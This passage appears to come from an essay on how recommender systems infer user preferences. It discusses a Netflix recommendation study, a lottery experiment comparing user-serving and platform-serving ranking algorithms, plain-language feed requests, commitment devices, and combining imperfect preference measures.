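To estimate the bonus, the researchers assumed that, after accounting for all the data the recommender had about a user, the remaining differences in what it showed were unrelated to the user's tastes. They checked the model against an experiment that randomly gave some categories more space. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with how they did switch.

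The researchers then compared the people to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who do not get the recommendation. They attributed 51.3% of the difference in viewing to the first group's greater interest in the title to begin with. Another 6.8% was the effect a recommendation would have on an average user. The remaining 41.9% arose because recommendations have a larger effect on the people Netflix targets. For a title that one average user in 1,000 would watch without a recommendation, these shares would give roughly the following numbers of viewers:

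| Per 1,000 users | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Users whom Netflix targets | 16 | 30 |

The larger effect on targeted users might mean that Netflix gives them useful advice, but prominence alone could also produce it. A prominent picture that doubled everyone's chance of watching would add more viewers among people who were already interested, even if they learned nothing from it.

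Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing the system with a list of popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%, and that going back to an older method, matrix factorization, would reduce it by 4%. They decline to put a precise value on the recommendations for users. Their method removes the effect of the current recommendation from V, the estimate of what people want, but V still includes habit, cliffhangers and tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form. Identifying a laundered preference would require removing influences like these too.

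### Starting from stated preferences

Schleef's analysis covers 284 Americans. Each first stated the lowest certain payment they would accept instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. Schleef used this answer to calculate how much each person should value other lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. Participants then chose from 20 lists of ten lotteries. An algorithm ranked the lotteries in half of the lists by their calculated value to the participant, while a "platform" algorithm ranked the rest by both that value and how little they would cost a platform to provide.

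With the platform algorithm, participants chose lotteries that paid an average of $0.70 less than the baseline of about $6. Judged by their stated attitude to risk, they were $0.57 worse off per choice. They seem to have noticed a difference, because they took the top lottery 21% of the time, compared with 45% when the algorithm served only them.

Participants could then spend up to $1 to improve their chances of getting a particular algorithm for ten more rounds. On average they paid $0.14 towards the one that served them better. By Schleef's calculations, nobody stood to gain enough from the improved odds to make paying worthwhile, so the low average is unsurprising. It is more troubling that people who had gained more from the better algorithm did not reliably pay more for it. This matters for proposals to let users choose between ranking systems, as the social network Bluesky does by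 offering different feeds, because a person's choice of algorithm may be only weak evidence of which one serves them better.

The experiment infers V from one answer and a formula, so V is not known independently. Naming an acceptable sum is a way of pricing a bet, and people's prices for bets often conflict with their choices.

Schleef's results allow a rough check of how well calculated preferences match people's choices. The algorithm that served participants always put the lottery with the highest calculated value at the top, and people tend to choose whatever is at the top. Yet participants chose a different lottery 55% of the time. Some of those choices were probably careless or between lotteries of nearly equal value. But the calculated preferences left out much of what influenced people, or people's preferences were less neat than the formula assumed.

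### Asking in plain language

Watch time does not show why somebody watched, so Brown argues that a recommender could hardly respect people's considered wishes without asking about them. Recent work includes Facebook's new controls and *Compass* (2026), which continually adjusts social media feeds based on reflections that people provide while using them.

A written request has some advantages over clicks. "Less celebrity gossip" applies to thousands of stories at once, including ones the user has never seen. People can also make requests when no tempting headline is in front of them, which lets the analyst observe what they want in a setting that ordinary click records don't cover.

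Requests do less to supply missing knowledge. People can only ask for kinds of content they can think of, and they may misunderstand what they already see. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah infers that she has been behaving like a conservative and resolves to see less of her conservative relatives. But the system may be showing her these posts because of where she lives. If the system explained this, it would correct her false belief before she asked for anything, so an explanation could partly launder her preferences.

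The question's wording also frames the answer. Asking "What do you want less of?" may bring recent annoyances to mind, while "What do you want more of?" may prompt a list of good intentions. The software then has to interpret the answer, for instance by deciding whether "less politics" covers a dispute about a local school. To test the effect of wording, a platform could ask the same users both questions some weeks apart and keep the requests that appear in both sets of answers. It could also ask users whether they still agree with their requests after a week with the resulting feed. These checks would be closer to Hausman's comparison of framings than a single instruction is.

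Some users may have no settled preferences to report. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adult social media users, notes that young people often have weak or undecided party loyalties and depend more on algorithms for political news. If a platform asks them which political posts they prefer, their answers may come from the feeds they have been reading or from the question itself.

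The answer can still have value. In Brown's example, a lawyer discovers that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. She may be right to act on the wish, but the conversation is not evidence that she wanted to paint beforehand.

### Cheap answers and agreement between measures

Another objection is that people can state a preference without having to act on it, as when someone asks for documentaries but never has to watch one. If that person always picks comedies, their clicks might be better evidence of what they prefer.

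Researchers can attach consequences to people's stated preferences by asking them to commit to them. Brown cites a 2022 experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. These people did more than state a wish, because they gave up some freedom in order to use their phones less. The limits are some evidence of how much time people wanted to spend, but much weaker evidence of which posts they wanted to see.

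A more general reply is that imperfect measures can support each other. Suppose a person prefers one of two articles, clicks and written requests each identify the preferred one 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they are right about 84% of the time (49/58).

The gain depends on the two measures' errors being unrelated. If an alarming headline misleads people both when they click and when they rate the article, the measures will agree because of that bias. Agreement on a single pair of articles also proves little, because two measures of a preference that does not exist would still match half the time, as two coin tosses do. Agreement on 58% of 200 pairs would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the analyst would still have to rule out a shared bias.

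It therefore helps to combine measures that are likely to go wrong in different ways. If Omar skips alarming stories when he has time, asks for fewer of them on several occasions and rates them poorly after reading them, a designer can reasonably discount his hurried clicks. The measures did not agree in this way for political tweets in Milli and colleagues' study, so a designer who ranked those tweets by ratings instead of engagement would need another reason to trust the ratings.
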